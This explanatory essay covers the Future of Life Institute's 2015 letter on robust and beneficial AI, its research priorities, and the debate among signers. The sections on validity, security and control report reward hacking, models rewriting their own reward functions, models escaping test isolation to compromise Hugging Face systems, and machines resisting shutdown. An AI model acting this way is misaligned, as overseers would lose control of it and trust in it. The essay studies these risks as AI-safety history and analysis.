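# Near-term robustness and superintelligence control in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities letter

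## The letter, the Puerto Rico conference and the priorities document

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter supporting research on making artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". In a longer accompanying paper, the priorities document, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark gave examples of such research. They divided these into short-term priorities, for systems already in use or close to it, and long-term priorities, for systems that may surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The thousands of people who signed the letter included some who had spent years on the dangers of superintelligent machines and others who gave that prospect little weight. They soon disagreed publicly about how much attention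 each set of priorities deserved.

FLI was then less than a year old. The *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* on Timelines Wiki dates its founding to March 2014 and names five founders: Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics; and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page, volunteers ran the institute at first and Krakovna coordinated them. The University of Washington, in *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), described it as a volunteer organisation that worked to lessen existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-run future) and was concentrating for the moment on human-level AI. Tegmark gave a broader account in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), a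 short essay for the website Edge. The questions he said FLI was exploring with AI researchers, economists and lawyers included how machines would affect the job market and whether they would ever outdo people at every intellectual task.

### The conference in San Juan

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, records that FLI organised it with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and that Tallinn, a co-founder of both organisations, paid for it. The scientific organising committee was made up largely of established figures in the field, including Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Francesca Rossi, president of the main international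 AI conference; and the three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that roughly 70 researchers attended the conference, and that FLI had planned it for at least six months without telling journalists. The sessions ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says the organisers wanted candid discussion. Most of the speakers posted their slides afterwards, so the talks are fairly well documented, but the arguments that followed them are not.

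In a passage from his book *Life 3.0* quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, Tegmark later described the aim as moving the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working", which meant agreeing on projects that researchers could begin at once. The charity evaluator GiveWell recalls in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that, while looking into catastrophic risks for its Open Philanthropy Project, it had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about advanced AI. It paused that inquiry when it heard about the conference, and sent people to San Juan.

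Saturday morning was an overview, with one talk on each of the conference's four themes. Ryan Calo spoke on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future of the technology. Each theme then had its own three-hour session, with a few 20-minute talks and a panel.

| Session | Speakers | Matter for discussion |
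|---|---|---|
| Optimizing the economic impact of AI (Saturday afternoon) | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | How to collect the economic gains while limiting harm to the labour market |
| Creating human-level AI: how and when? (Sunday morning) | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Whether it will happen, when, and by engineering or by copying the brain |
| Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? (Sunday afternoon) | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Likely outcomes, containment, and whether "friendly AI" is possible |
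| Law & ethics (Monday morning) | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Liability, criminal uses of AI, military and financial systems |

Two of the four sessions dealt with AI at or beyond the human level, and two with the social effects of AI in general. No session dealt with the engineering problem of making present-day systems reliable. The closest was a question in the description of the law session about how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want. This is a little surprising, because computer science for robust AI takes up the longest part of the short-term half of the priorities document. The topic may have come up in the "free play/breakout sessions", which were scheduled for more than two hours each afternoon, or in written comments on the drafts, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

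### What the letter asks for

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. It cites recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles and a few other tasks. Once such abilities become commercial, it argues, even small improvements are valuable, which attracts investment and leads to further progress. AI's effect on society will therefore probably increase. The possible benefits are very large (the letter mentions an end to disease and poverty), so it is worth studying how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". AI research had mostly produced techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose. The letter recommends more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial as well: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

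Nothing else in the letter could count as a warning. It does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction", "risk" or "safety". Its closest reference to the distant future is the name of an earlier project, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, convened in 2008–09. Signers endorsed two propositions, that research on robust and beneficial AI is important and timely, and that concrete directions for it exist today. The letter only refers readers to the attached document for the directions themselves.

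*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (January 2015) contains the long-term material. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark begin the short-term half with economics, law and ethics, then cover four technical areas (verification, validity, security and control), which they revisit in the long-term half. They warn more than once against treating the examples as a complete list.

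Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use *beneficial* to mean good for society, and *robust* to mean that the benefits are "guaranteed" because the system reliably does what people want of it. A system can be robust in this sense without being beneficial. For example, a program that screens job applicants exactly as its owner intends is robust from the owner's point of view, but it could still leave society worse off. That problem is more a matter for the economists and lawyers on the list than for the programmers.

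The document does not define *superintelligence*. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, as it does in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the document cites. The long-term half of the document has a lower threshold: systems that learn with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks, by any margin. An *intelligence explosion* is a process rather than a level of ability. The document describes it as rapid, sustained self-improvement: an AI system builds a better one, which is also better at building AI systems, and so on. Superintelligence could in principle arrive without this process, through decades of ordinary human research, so it remains possible even if an explosion is implausible. The idea of an intelligence explosion was loose enough in 2009 that some members of the AAAI panel wanted research simply to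 define it better. Both terms enter the document's argument only at the end of the long-term half, in the section on control.

### Who signed, and when

The range of signers is the letter's most unusual feature. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of keeping superhuman AI friendly; Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Musk, who had spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. They also included Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory; Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI; Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI; and Horvitz, a former AAAI president who had co-chaired its panel on long-term futures. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, all three founders of DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia signed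 too. FLI's page lists Russell first, Musk 37th and Yudkowsky 48th.

Two of the signers, Etzioni and Daniel Weld, had written about near-term safety in 1994. The document quotes their paper, in which they argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

Signing the letter did not require attending the Puerto Rico conference. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Dietterich all attended. LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz and Norvig do not appear in the group photograph or in the participants' biographies that FLI collected in *The Future of AI* (2015), although Horvitz and Norvig sat on the organising committee. Both records are incomplete, so the omissions only suggest that these four did not attend. A participant wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's site (2015) that the letter was already circulating at the conference.

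The number of signatures depends heavily on the date:

- On 11 January 2015, the day of release, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) gave a figure of over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers.
- Three days later the University of Washington wrote of hundreds.
- By the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, AAAI's quarterly, the editor of the reprinted letter (2015) could report nearly 7,000.
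- In the copy of the priorities document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted after publication, the count is over 8,000.
- FLI's page now shows 11,251.

The magazine's editor found filmmakers, artists, health-care workers and students among the thousands who signed the letter after 11 January, so only the count from that date is a useful guide to opinion inside the field.

FLI's page also gives the letter a publication date of 28 October 2015, which has misled people about the order of events. The letter was released on 11 January, the date on both CSER's notice and FLI's own announcement, Jesse Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). FLI launched a new website that October, according to its *2015 a year in review*, and its page for the January conference also has an October date. Both dates most likely record when the pages went up on the new site.

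*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the published version of the priorities document, describes the signatures as being "in support of the research priorities outlined here". That is a stronger reading than the letter's wording supports. The letter presents the document as a set of examples, so a person could sign in good conscience while thinking half of them were a poor use of money.

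### Two versions of the document

The priorities document kept changing after the letter came out. One version is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the release, and Russell and colleagues published the final text in *AI Magazine* on 31 December. On 14 January the University of Washington quoted the letter's closing sentence as the document's conclusion. Either the university's writer confused the two texts, which have the same title, or that week's draft of the document ended with the same sentence.

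The body of the paper changed little between January and December. The published text adds a question about whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. The question about legal responsibility for such weapons changed from how to distribute it to how to keep it attached to specific human beings. Some technical suggestions disappeared, including a passage on numerical methods for machine learning and a list of computational models of ethical reasoning. The January version already included the story of Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the published text adds that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

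The conclusions differ more. The January version ends with the hope that AI will remain robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests". The December version drops that phrase and instead reports that people have called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a label the authors "vigorously contest". It also asserts that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the future impact of their work is beneficial. It does not name the people who used the label or explain why the words about alignment were dropped.

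Long-term research remains a priority in the published text despite the deletion. The text still contains the passage on the difficulty of "aligning" the values of powerful systems with human ones, and the pages on self-improving machines, systems that resist being switched off, and superintelligence. Neither version contains a budget, a ranking or any other indication of how to divide effort between the short-term and long-term lists.

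## The short-term and long-term priorities compared

The short-term half of the priorities document defines the four technical areas that both lists share, and gives three of them a question that an engineer might ask:

- Verification means proving that a system satisfies stated formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour. ("Did I build the right system?")
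- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties.
- Control means keeping meaningful human power over a system after it starts to operate. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

### What a proof leaves open

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write verification theorems in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose an engineer proves such a theorem about a robot vacuum cleaner, where φ is that every small object on the floor is dirt, and ψ is that the robot removes all the dirt and nothing else. An earring on the carpet makes φ false. If the robot vacuums up the earring, the theorem is still true, because it only covers floors where φ holds.

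The other kind of failure can occur even when the environment behaves as expected. Russell and colleagues take their example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps out the dirt it has collected and collects it again. If the room holds 50 grams of dirt, cleaning it once scores 50, while a hundred rounds of dumping and collecting score 5,000 and leave the floor no cleaner. The robot did what ψ required, but ψ is mistaken because it measures the dirt collected when the owner cares about the state of the floor.

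The two failures can also combine. For example, the requirement ψ might be that no dirt remains in view of the robot's camera, and the assumption φ that the camera can see the whole floor. If someone moves a sofa and it blocks part of the camera's view, φ is false, and the robot can satisfy ψ while leaving dirt behind the sofa. The requirement would have been good if φ had been true.

Proving that a system satisfies a specification ψ doesn't show that ψ describes good behaviour. That would require a second theorem, that any behaviour satisfying ψ is good, and nobody has the formal definition of "good" needed to state it. Russell and colleagues note that even for ordinary software, a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

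If a far more capable machine were given the "as much dirt as possible" requirement, the error would be the same, but the machine would have more ways to raise its score. It could tip out the flowerpots, or feed false readings to the sensor that weighs the dirt, which is quicker than cleaning. The owner of an ordinary robot would notice the mess and switch it off. A machine that could predict this, and that picked whichever plan collected the most dirt, would favour plans in which nobody reached the switch. The validity problem would then also be a control problem, and a security problem for anyone trying to confine the machine. Much of what is new in the long-term list comes from this dependence between the areas.

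### Verification

By 2015 software verification had some successes, including seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware) that its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Russell and colleagues suggest building AI systems on such foundations and also verifying the AI designs themselves, component by component. Verifying the designs is harder because a robot may work in a house its designer has never seen, whereas a conventional program runs on a machine its author understands. One way around this is to prove only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has.

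Guarantees are harder still to obtain for systems that learn. The available ones have the form P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, meaning that after enough training examples the error rate will very probably be small. Most of these results assume that the examples are drawn independently from a single unchanging source. Even under that assumption, a meaningful guarantee requires an impractically large number of examples.

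Most of this carries over to the long-term list, since low-level bugs matter at least as much in a powerful system as in a weak one. The long-term list adds systems that modify themselves, possibly many times. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can rewrite its own planning program, but installs a new version only after proving it safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so proving it safe requires some assurance that whatever it proves is true. If both versions reason in the same formal system T, then T has to prove, for every relevant statement P, that "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, shows that T can prove this only for statements it already proves. If T could prove it for every P, T would be inconsistent. The robot could still verify a successor that reasons in a suitably weaker system, but then each rewrite would lose some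 reasoning power.

Russell and colleagues present this as an obstacle to using formal methods "in the obvious way". They leave open whether anyone can overcome it, and whether other methods of similar strength would have the same problem.

OpenAI is aiming at something weaker than proof. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of each major training run. OpenAI treats these as an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is an informal version of the successor problem, because an argument about one model does not automatically cover the next.

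### Validity

Under the short-term priorities, people decide what good behaviour means in each application and write rules for it, such as how a self-driving car should act in an emergency. Some ethical standards may take too long to compute then, so designers may need faster approximations.

Russell and colleagues doubt that hand-written rules will be practical for systems that act across many domains. They give the example of a body of law, which nobody could turn into a utility function (a formula that scores every outcome). A literal version would work badly anyway, because people have to interpret law case by case. The long-term list therefore includes research on systems that learn values. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers the preferences that would make those actions rational. A vacuum cleaner could watch its owner sweep and infer a preference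 for clean floors, so nobody would have to specify that preference by hand. However, the method assumes that the owner is rational or nearly so. If the owner hides dirt under the rug before guests arrive, the machine might learn to do the same.

The long-term list also includes more basic questions, such as how an agent should reason when its computing time is limited or when it is part of the environment it reasons about. Another is whether a concept that a system learned in familiar settings will still apply in radically new ones.

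Russell and colleagues expected very capable systems to manipulate their reward signals under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. They compared this effect to Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). The false reading from the dirt sensor in the vacuum example is one case. Researchers now usually call such manipulation reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as closely related to specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, as the dirt-dumping robot does.

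*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. The models learned to game them and sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. The rate of rewriting was below 1% in environments held back from training, but neither retraining the models against gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review rates the evidence from this experiment and a second study as consistent but weak. The main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

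Less drastic exploits can be more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a variant made from it by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This fits the 2015 worry about reward signals, though the result covers only one model family on one benchmark.

### Security

The short-term security research is mostly about outside attackers. As AI systems take on critical roles, they become a larger share of what attackers can target. Verified software could prevent flaws like Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed data on many web servers, and machine learning could help detect intrusions. All of this research remains useful for more capable systems. Russell and colleagues don't predict whether progress in AI will make security easier or harder overall, although they think cryptography favours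 defenders.

The long-term list adds "containers", closed environments for AI systems with unsolved validity and control problems. This stretches the document's definition of security, because the threat is now the AI system itself. The document suggests designing each system and its container together if no container works in general.

Containers are probably the clearest case of a long-term priority becoming a practical concern. In 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) acknowledges this and adds that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the episode is much better evidence about the containers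 than about how the models behave in ordinary use.

Containment is the first layer of protection in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), followed by monitoring when staff use a model and further safeguards at release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its current environments are impossible to breach. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to escape them, which is quite close to the 2015 suggestion that developers use a system's strengths and weaknesses to design its container.

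### Control

Controlling near-term systems means dividing work between people and machines. A person "in the loop" typically approves each action, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in. Russell and colleagues consider automated vehicles a good setting for studying how a machine should hand control back to a person. The driver may be slow or distracted, but the car has no incentive to resist giving up control.

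A more capable system might have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it selects the actions that best complete its task, staying on is a natural subgoal, since a vacuum cleaner collects no dirt when it is off. The document calls systems that don't behave like this *corrigible*, and suggests looking for utility functions or decision processes that would produce them. Similar reasoning applies to acquiring resources. Electricity, a floor plan and a locked door would all help the machine collect more dirt, though none is part of its task.

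One proposed research topic is how far discounting the future would weaken a system's tendency to gather resources. Suppose a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so gathering resources for later use is rarely worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps about nine-tenths of its value. Heavy discounting would presumably also make the system bad at long projects. Another proposed topic is "domestic" goals, which are limited in scope.

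OpenAI's recent measures are mostly control in the short-term sense. According to EconoTimes, its central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and output also stops if the system becomes unavailable. The system doesn't make a model corrigible, but it is useful whether or not the model is. It also applies long before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) warns that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

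Such methods may not keep working on future AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that safety techniques which work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. A reliable off switch on a household robot is weak evidence that an off switch would work on a machine that can predict when someone will use it.

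### How much space each area gets

The figures below come from a hand count of the words in the copy that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark posted in 2016. The count covers only running text, without headings or bracketed citations, and treats hyphenated compounds as one word. The *AI Magazine* version has nearly the same text, but its citations give names and years, which would inflate the count. Each figure is rounded to the nearest ten, so the columns don't add up exactly.

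| Area | Short-term list | Long-term list |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 450 | none |
| Law and ethics | 580 | none |
| Introduction to the technical areas | 160 | 190 |
| Verification | 490 | 320 |
| Validity | 390 | 580 |
| Security | 250 | 250 |
| Control | 120 | 680 |
| Total | 2,450 | 2,030 |

The short-term list is about a fifth longer than the long-term list, but only because it includes economics, law and ethics. Without those topics, it has about 1,420 words, and the long-term list is over 40% longer. Control gets more than five times as much space in the long-term list as in the short-term list, or about four times as much without the two long quotations at the end.

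These figures do not show how research effort should be divided. AI researchers in 2015 already knew what software verification was, while many would have needed an explanation of why a machine might avoid being switched off. A single sentence can also stand for a large research programme, as the one on basic income does. The amount of existing written material probably affected the length of each list too. The long-term list cites at least six technical reports produced in 2014 by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, while the short-term list cites none of them. The short-term passages on verification and validity were also slightly longer in the January version, though nothing suggests that those areas were considered less important by December.

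### What "long-term" means

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" are ambiguous. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, describe short-term issues as immediate or imminent and longer-term ones as less certain. An issue could fit both descriptions or neither, because the first is about time and the second is about confidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four matters of degree that people mix together under these labels: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects on society are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

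The priorities document defines its long-term list mainly by AI's level of ability. Timing matters only in its argument for funding long-term research as insurance, which depends on a non-negligible chance of developing such AI "in the foreseeable future".

The other three distinctions, which concern how long effects last, how certain they are and how extreme they are, fit the two lists less well. Several short-term items could have effects that last for generations, such as greater inequality along lines of race, class and gender, or autonomous weapons in the hands of oppressors. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such long-term effects of present technology because they don't fit clearly under either label. Certainty doesn't separate the lists either, since forecasts of which jobs AI will automate are also uncertain. The document does say that failures of validity could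 do more harm in powerful systems. But Critch and Krueger find no direct discussion of existential risk in it, and the closest it comes is quoting a Stanford study about superintelligences that might threaten humanity. They also argue that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. If so, the document's threshold would be in the wrong place for sorting risks by severity.

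The document uses "long-term" mainly to mean "more capable", so the label does not reliably show when a problem will matter. Reward manipulation and containment have already become practical problems, whether or not any system outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. This supports Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who argue that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected and that research directions and policies chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes.

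The ambiguity has also confused arguments between signers. In 2016 Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon and that it was therefore no threat to humanity. But Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence had never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risks now.

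## How signers and critics weighed the two

The priorities document makes only one argument for funding its long-term list. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compare the research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even though it is unlikely. The argument has four premises:

1. There is a non-negligible chance that AI systems will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future.
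2. The research needs only a modest investment.
3. Useful work can start now, before such systems exist.
4. Long-term research can add to short-term research without displacing it.

The document states the first two and implies the other two by calling work on corrigible systems "tractable and useful" and describing long-term research as an addition to the short-term list.

A house fire is bad by definition, but the uncertain event in the document is the success of AI research, which its authors expect to bring huge benefits. The argument from insurance therefore also requires a real chance that success would go badly, and some reason to think that the proposed research would make this less likely.

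A rough calculation shows that the value of the research depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose the chance of such AI is 10%, the chance that it then causes a disaster is 10%, and research would prevent one such disaster in a hundred. The research then lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the research is worth up to $10 billion. If it would prevent only one disaster in a million, it is worth up to $1 million. The document gives none of these figures, so its argument supports some long-term research but doesn't establish how much.

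### Whether the chance is negligible

Russell and colleagues admit that researchers' estimates vary widely, but argue that few people would be very confident that the chance is negligible, given the record of such predictions. Besides Rutherford's "moonshine", they cite the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Both men were too pessimistic, whereas AI has a history of excessive optimism. Popular Science complained in January 2015 that the field's most promising applications always seemed to be 10 or 20 years away. Either kind of error is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, which is almost enough to support the first premise.

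Two signers came close to rejecting the premise. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), LeCun described human-level AI as a difficult, perhaps hopeless, goal. The magazine paraphrased him as saying that this made superintelligence "moot for the foreseeable future". Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, thought the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Neither gave a probability, and George's remark is compatible with, for example, a 10% chance of such a system within 30 years, a risk most people would insure against. LeCun's view is harder to reconcile with the premise.

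Dietterich and Horvitz made a more technical objection in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (October 2015), arguing that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a program has to check all 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no choices in a planning problem. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, because 2^10 is 1,024. An AI system that built a successor a thousand times faster would gain very little on this problem. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who had co-chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, made a similar point to Popular Science. According to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), Michael Littman of Brown University did too.

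Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that self-improvement would accelerate without limit, but it is a weaker objection to the first premise. People face the same computational limits and get by with approximations, so those limits don't restrict machines to human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz also conceded that nobody had studied the intelligence explosion formally and that self-design could still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

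Selman went further and doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians. He thought the barriers might be fundamental. Events in 2026 have made that doubt untenable. AI was central to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) covers AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, though most experts had expected n log n to be the best possible bound. These results don't prove that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they remove one of the main reasons for thinking it impossible in practice.

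### Whether capable AI would be dangerous

Some sceptics instead disputed the unstated premise that an intelligent system must also be autonomous. A system can be very good at answering questions without having goals of its own. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's view that the dystopian picture of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". LeCun drew the same distinction, according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

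The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because developers can add autonomy on purpose and now sell AI models as agents that work for hours without supervision. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe traced the danger to deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, not to a machine developing a will of its own.

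Dafoe and Russell were replying to Etzioni's September 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which argued that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, a category that included over 92% of the answers.

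The reply, Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), made three main points:

- The survey had asked about timing and never about danger. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted him among those who saw no threat.
- Bostrom had asked about danger. More than half of the respondents in his survey of highly cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.
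- A risk more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as climate change does.

They were right that the survey couldn't support a conclusion about danger. It measured only whether AAAI fellows thought superintelligence was close. The fellows have done well on that question so far, since the ten-year window closed in March 2026 without a system that met Bostrom's definition. In a response in November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but wrote that "time will tell" on the rest.

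Etzioni told Inverse that investigating the long term "has merit" on rational timescales, but he objected to speculation and to what he saw as Musk's religious imagery. In *Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So* (Bloomberg, February 2015), Dina Bass and Jack Clark reported that Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between signers who saw superintelligence as a significant existential risk and signers such as Etzioni, who thought one-sided media attention was impugning the field. Accounts of the letter often cite this as Tegmark seeking common ground with Etzioni himself, but the article mentions Etzioni as an example of one camp and does not describe a private agreement between the two men. They did agree to some extent in a later joint interview with the Seattle radio station KUOW, where Etzioni thought people were too afraid of AI and Tegmark wanted more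 focus on the upside.

### Whether to start now

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who also signed the letter, accepted that superintelligence might come but, in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, called it "not a problem that needs immediate attention". He cited his survey of 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years. He added that a healthy research community was already working on the safeguards and would probably have them ready in time, though this argument for waiting depends on other people having started early.

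Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, drew the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. In the essay that CRASSH also published, he wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and that "we need that time". He wanted to start with present problems, such as designing AI that people can understand and control, to prepare for later ones. On this view, one reason to work on the short-term list is that it helps with the long-term one.

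One of FLI's first grants funded a project on superintelligence by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which was to model this trade-off. The project summary in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives reasons on both sides. Superintelligent systems would probably not appear for many years or resemble current designs, which favours building general research capacity over solving specific problems. People are also better at answering questions close at hand. However, later researchers can still do the long-term work, but only current researchers can solve near-term problems in time. This last point is probably the best argument for putting the short-term list first.

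The strength of this argument depends on how long the field has before superintelligence arrives. Fifty years would leave time for several generations of researchers, but with only ten, students starting a doctorate now would have just a few working years before then.

### How much is modest

Selman, who contributed to both the letter and the priorities document, accepted long-term research but wanted very little of it. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that superintelligence was a job for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem. He compared them to physicists who calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe as pure research. He said superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, but "not that big of a worry for us". His view is compatible with the insurance argument, because a modest investment could mean a few salaries or, if the possible loss is great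 enough, a programme a hundred times larger.

Dietterich and Horvitz were clearer about priorities. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, however slight and distant the danger might seem, which more or less concedes the insurance argument. The next sentence begins "More importantly" and urges the field to focus intensively on nearer problems. They list five:

- bugs in AI software, including systems that fail in situations their designers did not foresee;
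- cyberattacks, for example through manipulated training data;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system carries out an instruction too literally;
- shared autonomy, where a person has to take over from a machine quickly and may not know what is going on;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

Their example of the third item is a self-driving car that goes 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They add that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. If so, some of the same research would serve both lists, which complicates the ranking. However, a method that works for the car might fail for a system able to work around its safeguards.

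Dietterich and Horvitz had softened their position during the year. An earlier version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), came out in January, two weeks after the letter. It contained the remark that others have attributed to them, that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". The next sentence, quoted less often, says that a great deal of work remains on the risks of relying on AI. The January version listed three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The October version dropped the science-fiction line, listed five risks, and called for "deeper study" of whether superintelligence could cause even temporary losses of control.

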